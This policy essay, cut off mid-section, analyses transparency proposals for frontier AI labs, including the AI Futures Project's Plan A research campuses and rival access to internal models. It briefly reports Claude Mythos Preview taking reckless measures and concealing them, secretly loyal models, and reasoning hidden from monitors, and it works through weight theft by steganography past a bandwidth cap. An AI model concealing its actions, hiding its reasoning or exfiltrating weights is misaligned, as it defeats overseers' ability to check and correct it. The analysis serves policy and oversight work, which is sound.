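# Radical transparency proposals for AI laboratories, and what partial disclosure would reveal

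## What outsiders can see of AI development now

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about the models they sell, much less about how they build them, and even less about models that only their own staff can use. Some researchers and policy writers want these companies to disclose far more. The most far-reaching plan would open nearly all frontier research to the public while the work is under way. More modest plans would place outside reviewers inside the companies or require the companies to report to a regulator. Judging any of these plans requires some knowledge of how a model is developed and what the public can read about each stage.

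### From training to release

A model begins with a training run, in which a developer's computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. For example, a thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model could run it on rented computers, and the developer could not switch it off. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training or models more efficient or capable, such as a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. A company can give away the weights and still keep its methods secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases of downloadable weights, none of which included the recipe for the training data.

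AI companies often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff, well before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that companies spend weeks or months testing and improving a model internally before a possible release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use highly capable internal models to automate AI research itself, with limited outside oversight.

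Much of what staff can learn about a model at this stage comes from its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. For instance, a model told to fix a faulty program might write that deleting the test would be easier than fixing the program. Companies differ in how much of this text they later show to customers.

Releases usually happen in steps. Google, for example, describes a process that may start with internal testing, then expand to trusted testers outside the company, a small portion of users, and later more countries and languages.

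METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that people outside a company have reason to care about a model before it goes on sale. Testing before sale suits products such as cars, where the main danger is to the customer. But even before a powerful AI model is released, someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended while staff rely on it. The risk of theft begins with training and continues even if the company stops using the model, because the weights remain on its machines. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper, argues that when companies use their best systems to speed up research, internal decisions determine which models the public gets later, and when. This applies even if every released model is safe.

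The public normally receives no documents about a model during its training and internal deployment, although laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now call for reports on internal use. The main public document is the system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Developers customarily publish the card when they release the model, but they sometimes don't. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

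Two other kinds of document, safety cases and risk reports, deal more directly with danger. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a model or practice is acceptably safe. For example, a developer might argue that an internal model could not copy its own weights out of the company, and support each step with test results. A risk report collects the evidence for and against serious risk, and its writers do not have to argue that the model or practice is safe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a risk report, with sections on how the company monitored training and on the model's ability to keep secrets.

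### Four questions about any disclosure

These documents and the proposals to extend them differ in what the company discloses, to whom, how soon, and how anyone can check it.

Charnock and colleagues sort what a company could disclose about its internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A test score would fall under capabilities, and a list of tasks staff give the model would fall under usage. A company could disclose a lot about capabilities while saying nothing about usage.

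The right audience for a disclosure depends on its content, since some facts are useful to a regulator but harmful if made public. Maheshwari and colleagues intend their indicators of insider threat, such as the risk that an employee misuses a model, mainly for confidential submission to regulators. Timing also matters because people need notice to prepare. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, told Transformer that the public should hear of new capabilities closer to the moment when a company notices them. He also complained that companies assess their own work, which is the problem behind the fourth question. One remedy is an outside audit. Another is legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing, which makes false statements riskier for the company.

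The Mythos system card, which is public and covers more than test scores, is a useful case for testing the questions. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post about the document, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic describes its use of the model. Staff had come to use it broadly, often with more freedom and less frequent human interaction than they gave earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions seemed to conceal that they had done so. Outsiders lack this kind of information about internal use, but they received it only after the period it describes, and they have no independent record to compare it with. The card's account of work by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, is easier to verify because the group has its own report. Anthropic corrected the account a day after publication to match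 the latest version of that report.

### The delay between internal and public models

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He gave no data for the figure.

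Kokotajlo expected the delay to grow. He thought companies would tighten security and divide their staff into separate groups, and automated research would involve fewer people who could talk about it. Leaders would also fear that the public would react badly and that rivals might race harder to catch up. But he allowed that a model that learned continuously from millions of customers would be difficult to hide.

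Other researchers are divided. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public deployment. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by employees and the industry's habit of boasting. These expectations come from a small group and do not measure any actual delay.

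There is a firmer figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had access to it for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An early version entered internal use on 24 February 2026, and the system card is dated 7 April, 42 days later. This is shorter than the low end of Kokotajlo's range, but he counts from when the capability first exists, possibly during training, while the six weeks start when staff gained access. One model is also too few to establish what is typical.

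Estimating how far an internal model is ahead of the public one requires a rate of progress as well as the delay in months. A common measure of progress is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles at a steady rate, the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, that factor is about 1.7 for a delay of three months and about 4.8 for a delay of nine months. So if the best public model could manage tasks of ten hours, the best internal one could manage tasks of between about 17 and 48 hours.

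The doubling time is contested. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements and obtained 3.9 months for models with downloadable weights and 5.5 months for closed models. Four months is therefore close to the faster of the two results, although the models at issue here are mostly closed. The slower rate reduces the hidden advantage considerably, as this calculation shows:

| Delay before announcement | Factor if task length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 5.5 months |
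|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 3.1 |

All these figures assume that progress inside the companies follows the trend visible from outside. If internal models speed up the research that produces their successors, the true factor would be larger. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, since a model could make a sudden advance in one field, such as hacking, without much change in the general trend.

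One participant in the interview study expected companies to keep their strongest model in-house and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The participant reasoned that the strongest model would be uneconomical to offer, and that competitors could use access to it to train imitations of their own. If so, outsiders would never receive the internal model, a possibility that no estimate of the release delay captures.

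### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Disclosure across the industry is easier to measure for released models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, awards companies points for what they make public. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other products can run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, covers 13 companies and uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects afterwards. The Brazilian magazine Exame still treated this edition as the current one in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

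The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Among the better-known frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models. Google said it withheld its computing figures because competitors could combine them with other details to work out its methods. That is a serious argument about algorithmic secrets, but it does not explain the gaps in safety information. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat its risk evaluation.

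The latest average is not directly comparable with those of 2023 (37) and 2024 (58), although it wipes out most of the gain between them. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and assessed some companies for the first time. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as those for which the researchers have to search public sources.

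Some of the decline is nevertheless real, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

The index reveals very little about internal models. Wan and colleagues scored each company on a single flagship model as of May 2025 and left out developers that had released nothing that year. The most relevant indicator gives a point for describing the stages of a model's release, which may include internal deployment. Seven companies earned it. Another indicator, "internal products and services", covers the company's own products that run on the flagship model. Others touch on plans for future models or how computing power is divided among teams. None of the 100 indicators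 covers how capable the company's best unreleased model is or what staff allow it to do. A company could score close to full marks while its researchers worked every day with a much stronger model whose abilities it had never described in public.

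## Total research transparency: publishing nearly all frontier research

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, wants outsiders to see AI models while companies are still building them. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

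Neither government trusts the other, so a deal of this kind requires each to see how the other uses its computers. The group's preferred version, total research transparency, goes much further. It would let anyone in the world see nearly all frontier research at once, including code, training methods and experiments, while the model weights stayed secret. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published a long interview with him, list this openness as the plan's second principle. The full plan depends on a treaty, with auditors from both governments on site, so no company could adopt it alone.

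### How the public would see inside

Plan A separates two kinds of datacentre. Inference datacentres would only run finished, approved models, for example to answer customers' questions. They could accept any request, but only the model's verified output could leave, so that nobody could smuggle the model's weights out in its answers.

Training and experiments would take place in separate research datacentres. The group considers these far more dangerous, because a company could use them to have AI systems build better AI systems at great speed. Technology companies would still own and run them. Several companies would share one guarded campus, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would check that each company recorded what it did. The records would go into three databases:

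- The opaque internal database would hold the weights, some of the training data, some hyperparameters (the settings for a training run) and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it works. No human could look at any of this directly.
- The transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and chains of thought. Only people on the campus could read it directly.
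- The public database would hold a copy of everything that entered or left the campus, with a log of what the researchers did there and what outsiders asked for.

Suppose an academic wants to know whether a company has rewarded a model for the content of its chain of thought, a practice that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. She could pay for an AI system on the campus to search the transparent internal database and write a two-page report. The link out of the campus would carry only about one megabyte a second, so she would bid for space on it in a continuous auction. The report would also go into the public database, where anyone could read it for free. If she were still unsure, she could rent computing power on the campus and run an experiment on an unfinished version of the model. The group wants the public to have the same access as the company's researchers, and neither would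 handle the weights.

How customers' conversations are handled depends on how dangerous the work is. AI systems that do AI research would run on the research campus. Systems that help build robots or chips, or that work on subjects such as engineered pandemics, would run in inference datacentres but keep logs. Guards would carry those logs to the campus for safety researchers to study. For most other uses, the systems could run without storing any record.

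People disagree about how much privacy would remain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blogger's critique, points out that the plan would let computing power equal to 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit) run worldwide with a full guarantee that nothing is stored. The equivalent of 100 billion could run without that guarantee, so the guaranteed share is about one part in a million. The blogger concludes that governments could easily read almost everything people do with AI. One of the plan's writers replied that the plan would still work with a much larger unrecorded share. He also argued that surveillance would be a greater danger under every other course the group had described except a shutdown of AI research.

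### What the slow link can and cannot stop

The cap on the outgoing link exists to protect the weights. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), at one byte each, takes up one trillion bytes. At one million bytes a second, a thief who controlled the entire link would need one million seconds to get the model out, or about 11.6 days. The time changes with the precision at which the thief stores each number and with the share of the link he can use:

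| Share of the link | Half a byte per parameter | One byte | Two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 days | 11.6 days | 23 days |
| 10% | 58 days | 116 days | 231 days |
| 1% | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |

The cap therefore slows theft without preventing it, and people who inspect the public record would have to catch the thief in time. A thief who bought the whole link for twelve days would be easy to notice, because a terabyte of meaningless numbers would appear in the public database. A more careful thief would use 1% of the link and hide the numbers inside ordinary-looking reports, a technique called steganography. That would take about three years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. But the free public copy would also make the thief's accomplice harder to identify, because he could download the database, as thousands of other people would, and extract the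 hidden numbers without requesting anything from the campus.

Thieves could also avoid the link by targeting the much faster connection that carries finished models from the research campus to the inference datacentres, so the weights need strong protection on that route too. One commenter asked the AI Futures Project whether outsiders could use distillation to train an imitation of a model. At one megabyte a second, the link could carry 86 gigabytes a day, or roughly 20 billion word fragments of text. Customers can already collect a model's answers for distillation, and the campus would add its full chains of thought.

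The cap also restricts honest outsiders. If one million AI systems on the campus each wrote 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes per token, they would together produce 400 megabytes a second, and the public could take out at most a quarter of 1% of it. In practice, "immediately public" would mean available to anyone who thought to ask and won the auction. Short reports from AI systems on the campus would make much better use of the link, but readers would have to trust the system that wrote the report, and a model's own summary of the records is poor evidence of whether it deceives people.

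### Three less open options

The group compares total research transparency with three alternatives. Under all four, the two governments could verify the deal, the weights would stay secure and the public would still have access to AI models.

Filtered transparency would place the researchers and their computers inside a guarded site. American and Chinese auditors would see enough to verify the deal and judge safety. Researchers could go home, and weights could be sent to the inference datacentres. Auditors' reports could also leave once both sides had approved them, perhaps with redactions. The amount of redaction is adjustable, and with very little, the public would learn almost as much as under total transparency.

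The next option, algorithmic security, would keep researchers and auditors on site and forbid them to send information out. Only model weights would leave the site. The auditors might know a great deal about the dangers, but outsiders would have to accept their judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

A shutdown would ban AI research that requires large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would count chips and visit buildings, and would not need to read anyone's code. The scenario includes such a halt, lasting about six months in 2029.

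| Option | What the public could examine | New training runs | Group's guess at the share of methods that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, on request | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports, perhaps with redactions | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | No new large-scale research to examine | No | No estimate |

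### Why publication adds only 20 points to the leak

The group bases its guesses on the kinds of progress it has in mind. It guesses that a third of all new methods would stay secret even under a policy of publishing them, and that nearly half would get out even under a policy of guarding them.

Some improvements are easy to communicate, such as a new architecture (the basic structure of a model) or a better procedure for adjusting the weights. Others are hard to pass on even when nobody tries to hide them, and these account for much of what total transparency would fail to share. A company might build a huge library of practice tasks for its models, tune its software to particular hardware, or find a method that works only at enormous scale. The library might remain in the opaque database, and the method would be useless to someone without the computers to apply it.

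Guards and redactions do little to contain improvements that are easy to explain, because researchers remember them. RAND, an American policy research institute, observes that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. An engineer who learns of a more efficient architecture at a guarded site can explain it to a friend the next day. On these guesses, filtered transparency would therefore still lose 47 of the 67 points. Forbidding people to leave the site would prevent a leak of 33 points, while withholding publication would prevent a leak of only 20.

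Twenty points is still a considerable amount over time. RAND reports that better algorithms have been worth roughly a threefold annual gain in effective computing power. If the leaked share applies evenly to this progress, a covert project would gain a factor of 3 raised to the power of the share times the number of years:

| Option | Gain to a covert project after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
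| Total research transparency | 4.4 times | 40 times |
| Filtered transparency | 2.8 times | 13 times |
| Algorithmic security | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |

After two years, the covert project would thus be about 1.5 times better off under publication than under filtering, and after five years it would be three times better off. Both differences would be smaller if the deal slowed algorithmic progress, as the group intends. The percentages are weak evidence, since the group calls them very rough and says its members are not security experts. It asks for forecasts that include how quickly the methods would leak. The present guesses make no distinction between a method that reaches a covert project immediately and one that arrives after three years, which is much less useful.

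### More people to judge the evidence

The group accepts this leak mainly because it expects governments to regulate AI better when outsiders can study the evidence. Officials who want to know whether a new architecture is dangerous can now ask few people besides employees of the company that built it, who have a financial interest in the answer. Rival companies would be better critics, since they gain when a competitor's recklessness is exposed, but all the companies have an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone could write a risk analysis or find mistakes in someone else's, and judges could check whether a regulator had treated a company fairly. Many more researchers could also test ways to make the newest models safe, since most people with the relevant skills work outside the companies that have those models.

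Ajeya Cotra of METR supports the idea on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Drawing on her work as an outside assessor, she adds that people who must justify every question in advance are unlikely to discover a danger nobody has thought of. With full access, they could start by reading how a company trains its models and follow up on anything that looked strange.

Governments can have more evidence and still disagree about what to do, as an episode in the scenario illustrates. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities while it works. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. They also see that safety cases, which rely on studying a model before deployment, would lose much of their value if the model kept changing afterward. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents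 bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* favours open AI science but objects that the plan contains no procedure for deciding what to ban. The post argues that the most powerful countries would get the bans they wanted, and that the result might have little to do with safety. One of the plan's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and preferred to let governments handle each case as it came. He argued that governments would still do better with shared evidence than they do now. That is plausible, but doing better than now falls short of the scenario, in which governments keep making wise choices.

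A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan imagined how it could fail through slow regulation. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics suspect that its model has become smarter in ways the tests miss. They write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. The regulator starts talks with India, but before they get anywhere, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The scenario illustrates a real constraint, because publication could lead many more people to raise alarms without adding anyone who can act on them. AI assistants might sort the complaints, but they would not speed up international negotiations.

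Making evidence public would probably help most by exposing errors in safety cases, because an outside expert can spot a false assumption that a few auditors missed. Its effect on the decisions themselves is harder to predict.

### Racing for secret methods

The group also expects openness to change what companies want to discover. In its view, a leading company's main advantage is its better algorithms. If every new algorithm became public immediately, it would give its inventor no lasting advantage, and companies would have less reason to hurry.

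The group's example is "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want to preserve readable chains of thought because people can check them for signs of trouble. But a company that abandoned readable text might get a stronger model, so each company has a reason to investigate neuralese before its rivals do. Under total transparency, a company could see that nobody else was seriously trying it, and would know that rivals would share the benefit if it tried. Under filtered transparency, the method might stay secret long enough to be profitable, which would give the company a reason to pursue it and to persuade the auditors that it was safer than it looked.

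Commenters on the plan objected that the first company to use a method can still win customers before others catch up. They added that researchers may work harder when they can publish, because publication brings recognition that secret work does not. According to one commenter, a co-author of the plan found this point compelling when a podcast host raised it, and conceded that any slowing of algorithmic progress would have to come mostly from regulation. That is a large concession, because rules on algorithms are the part of the plan that depends on officials who are overworked and presidents who have to bargain.

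The critics have some historical support. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the architecture on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses. A commenter who wants far more secrecy cites this as evidence that AI advances when researchers give their ideas away. Publication may weaken the motive for each discovery but still speed up the field, because every researcher can build on everyone else's latest results.

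Another commenter pointed out that companies might respond by investing only in research that others could not use, such as methods that require private data or special hardware. The AI Futures Project calls lower investment in algorithms "a feature, not a bug" and would rather see progress come from more computing power, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy. If companies did turn to methods tied to their own hardware, less would leak to covert projects, but outsiders would also find it harder to repeat and check the work.

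Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a mathematical model that gives some theoretical support to the idea that visibility can end a race. In the model, two companies compete, and each raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently destroy both companies' profits as it develops its technology. If each can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither company would gain by changing alone). But each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other had stopped. The first to stop is gambling that its rival is rational and will quickly learn that it has stopped.

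This result favours precise monitoring, which does not require publishing algorithms. Auditors on a guarded site could confirm that a company had stopped without releasing any of its methods. The model therefore supports filtered transparency about as well as total transparency. The case for total transparency rests on the claim that shared algorithms are not worth racing for, which the group's own concession weakens.

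### Hidden loyalties and broken rules

A company that trains an AI system shapes its values and could hide some of them. A system with a secret loyalty serves a particular person or group without its users' knowledge. For example, a company might train a model to give honest advice on every subject except investigations of the company's owner. Planned Obsolescence stresses the danger of secret loyalties in systems that governments and armed forces come to depend on, since whoever planted the loyalty could influence many important decisions.

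According to the group, total transparency would make this much harder because monitors would record every step of training and publish the record. Anyone who suspected a hidden loyalty could trace it to the training run that produced it. Under filtered transparency, government auditors might fail to do this because they are too busy, or because they notice a political bias but ignore it because they share it.

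The group claims that total transparency "basically kills this threat", unless the American and Chinese governments conspire to keep the secret. There is reason to doubt this, because the group's own design puts some of the training data in an opaque database that no human could directly view. A company could use that data to plant a loyalty, for instance with thousands of examples in which a model quietly protects one person's interests. The published code would show that the company had trained on the dataset, but not what the dataset taught the model. Outsiders could still run experiments on the model to look for the loyalty, but they would need some idea of whom it served and what triggered it. The argument would be stronger if automated checks covered the opaque data, or if a company could place data there only after auditors had examined it.

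Openness would also help outsiders catch companies that broke rules. Suppose the deal forbade training runs above a certain size, and a company divided one large run into several that each looked legal. If a small team of auditors used a standard set of checks, the company could learn to pass them, but it could not anticipate every analysis that thousands of strangers might run on the same records. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful because they know what a disguised training run looks like and would gain from exposing one.

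Cotra adds that transparency could make rules simpler. If everyone can see the work, a regulator can state a general principle, such as not training models to hide their reasoning, and critics can object as soon as a company violates its spirit. Lawyers would not have to specify exactly what a company must report, as they do when inspectors see little. This is one of the strongest arguments for the proposal, but the argument applies only to work on the monitored campuses, since the records would not show a model secretly trained elsewhere.

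### What a covert project would gain

The main drawback of publication is that it helps such covert projects. The AI Futures Project thinks they would still progress slowly, because they could copy algorithms but not chips. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of that is used for AI research. The hidden project therefore has about 1/200 as much computing power for research as everyone else combined.

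This number allows a rough comparison with the leak estimates. Suppose open research improves algorithms threefold each year for five years, or 243-fold in total, while the covert project discovers nothing of its own. The project's algorithms would be about 18 times behind with filtered transparency and about 6 times behind with total transparency. Its 200-fold shortage of chips would bring its overall disadvantage to about 3,700 times and 1,200 times, respectively. On these assumptions, publication would help the project substantially but still leave it very far behind.

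The number of chips a government could hide is uncertain. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the group, quotes its estimate. If China began to divert chips a year before the deal and both countries acted competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% confidence interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, according to the post. The same commenter asked what would stop a hidden project from developing the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to ban. Monitoring the open projects would not stop it, though the shortage of chips might slow it down.

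The shortage of chips would stop mattering if someone found a sufficiently efficient learning algorithm. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement believes researchers will probably discover one that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. He cites Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superintelligence once such a method was known. Controls on large datacentres would then achieve little. The commenter would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and punish anyone who spread it.

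The group accepts part of this, acknowledging in its plan that a new type of algorithm would go straight to any covert projects and that nobody could reverse this. It hopes to reduce the danger by having regulators steer companies away from such research and towards using more chips. Another commenter said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large scale, which would make such a discovery unlikely. He gave no source for the figure, and even if it is right, a single exception might be enough to create the danger.

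Secrecy is also unlikely to hold. An algorithm simple enough to run on modest hardware may be simple enough to remember, and researchers leave guarded sites with such ideas in their heads. Filtered transparency might therefore only delay the leak of the most dangerous kind of discovery, while total transparency would remove the delay. The 20-point difference between the two estimates is an average over many ordinary improvements, so it is a poor guide to this case. Another participant in the discussion noted that even if only the American and Chinese governments knew of the algorithm, each could run it in secret from the other. The first commenter agreed that this would probably end in disaster too, but thought any delay was worth having.

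Published methods could also make existing models more dangerous. One commenter worried that people around the world could apply newly published techniques to the models with downloadable weights they already have. A covert project would then not need to steal weights or train a model from scratch. If the deal collapsed, many laboratories would start the new race with the same up-to-date knowledge, which only a few companies have today.

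Some of these risks might justify starting with a less open system. A government could begin with filtered transparency and reduce the redactions later if covert projects turned out to be easy to detect. If it began with full publication, it could stop later but could not take back what it had already published. The group prefers total transparency because it judges bad regulation to be a greater danger than covert projects. The downsides it lists also include likely hostility from leading companies and much of the US government, and the risk that companies would avoid research that might embarrass them.

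### Smaller experiments in openness: OLMo and Marin

A few model developers already work largely in public. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models together with their training data, code, training logs and intermediate versions, which goes well beyond the downloadable weights that Mozilla surveyed. The OLMo 2 report describes sudden jumps in the model's error during training and links some of them to documents with long runs of repeated text. The institute also offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word, so users can look for the source of an odd claim.

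Marin, a project led by Stanford researchers, is closer to the live access of Plan A. Its members post a description of each experiment before they run it and leave the failures online. While they trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, outsiders could read about repeated jumps in the error and the team's decision to change the architecture partway through. The team also trained on data released by the Allen Institute, a small example of how openness lets one group build on another's work.

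In some respects both projects are more open than total research transparency, because they release weights as well as methods. Someone who suspected that OLMo had a hidden loyalty could search its training data, whereas Plan A would keep some training data secret.

The lessons for frontier companies are nevertheless limited. A 32-billion-parameter model is about 30 times smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, and some dangerous behaviour, such as the attempts at concealment that Anthropic described in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, may appear only in more capable systems. The methods behind OLMo and Marin are also worth far less to a rival than those of a leading company, so neither can show whether publication would stop a race or how much it would help a covert project. Finally, both teams chose to work in public, whereas employees of a company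 forced to publish its records could discuss awkward results in person and write down as little as possible.

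## Opening internal models to rival laboratories

A company can share a model without publishing how the model was made. In a 2026 online essay, a writer proposed a rule of this kind called internal model transparency. Once a company used a model for its own work, it would have to offer that model to researchers at rival companies. The writer would possibly extend access to trusted evaluators, but not to the public. Rivals would send the model tasks and receive its answers over the internet, as customers do now, and the weights would stay with the developer.

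Plan A depends on a treaty and on monitors in datacentres, whereas this rule could begin as an American law for American companies. It would not require a regulator to decide which models are safe. The writer wants to make research automation less profitable, so that companies slow down out of self-interest.

### The two-company example

The writer imagines that Google DeepMind's model, Gemini, earns an A in scientific research and a B- in coding. Anthropic concentrates on coding and brings its model, Claude, to an A-. Its researchers then use Claude to help build a new version, which earns an A+ in science and beats Gemini in DeepMind's own speciality, even though Anthropic had worked only on coding. Anthropic could repeat this in other fields, so every company wants to automate AI research before its rivals do.

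Under the rule, DeepMind's researchers could use the same Claude model as soon as Anthropic's could. If DeepMind also had better science data, which it would not have to share, it could combine the two to build a better science model than Anthropic. DeepMind would then have gained more than Anthropic from a coding model that Anthropic paid for.

Each company would therefore have a reason to let another pay for the best coding model and spend its own money on something it could keep to itself. If they all did this, coding models would improve more slowly, and the research that depends on them would slow too.

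The example works only if both companies get about the same benefit from the shared model. But a model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI system can improve another model. Clark reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% on it without a special harness and 44.7% with one built by Intology, a startup. Anthropic could share Claude, keep a better harness private and still automate research faster than DeepMind. The rule would have to cover harnesses too, or companies would shift their spending to them.

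### Evidence from companies that use rivals' models

On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while testing GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* explains that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products. OpenAI called its use "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reports. Internal model transparency would force Anthropic to restore the research access it withdrew and extend it to unreleased models.

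In January 2026, Anthropic also cut off xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using its models for coding. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told his staff that their productivity would suffer but that the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. OpenAI has decided to withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX has bought. The market research firm IDC (2026) thinks this gives SpaceX a stronger incentive to make its own model, Grok, a leader in coding. If losing a rival's model encourages a company to build its own, reliable access might discourage it from doing so, as the free-riding argument predicts.

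Access to a rival's coding tool did not persuade Google to stop developing its own, however. Some DeepMind teams, including people working on Gemini, used Anthropic's Claude Code in early 2026, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). Google still formed a new team to improve its own coding models. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told employees that better coding would be a step towards AI that can improve itself, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*.

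This is an imperfect test, because Google had no right to Anthropic's internal models and could have lost access at any time. A legal guarantee would remove the fear of being cut off. As the essay acknowledges, it would not remove the revenue motive. Keith Zhai, a startup founder quoted in The Star, called coding "the single easiest way to actually make money". Customers also give a company data that it can use to improve its next model. Even if the rule made research automation worthless as a private advantage, companies would keep building better coding models to sell, and those models would still speed up AI research.

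### What rivals would learn

While a developer was still using a model privately, researchers at rival companies could measure its abilities, look for signs of deception and try to make it break rules. They could have started testing Claude Mythos Preview weeks before it was announced. The essay suggests that safety teams at other companies might have found faults in the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

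OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily tried something similar. They published joint safety research in August 2025, the same month Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Companies may therefore be much more willing to let rivals test their models for safety than use them for research. Access for safety tests alone would reveal many of the same faults, but it would not reduce the reward for being first to automate research.

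A rival could not learn how a company had trained a model just by using the model. Paying customers can use Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, architecture, training data or methods, as *Behold Mythos!* notes. Testing also would not reveal how much freedom employees gave a model, what they used it for or whether anyone monitored it. A rival might find that a model sometimes deletes files without permission, but it would not know whether the developer had given the model access to important files.

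The public would learn even less, because it would depend on what the rivals published, and they might keep quiet about a fault their own models shared.

### Weakened copies and hidden models

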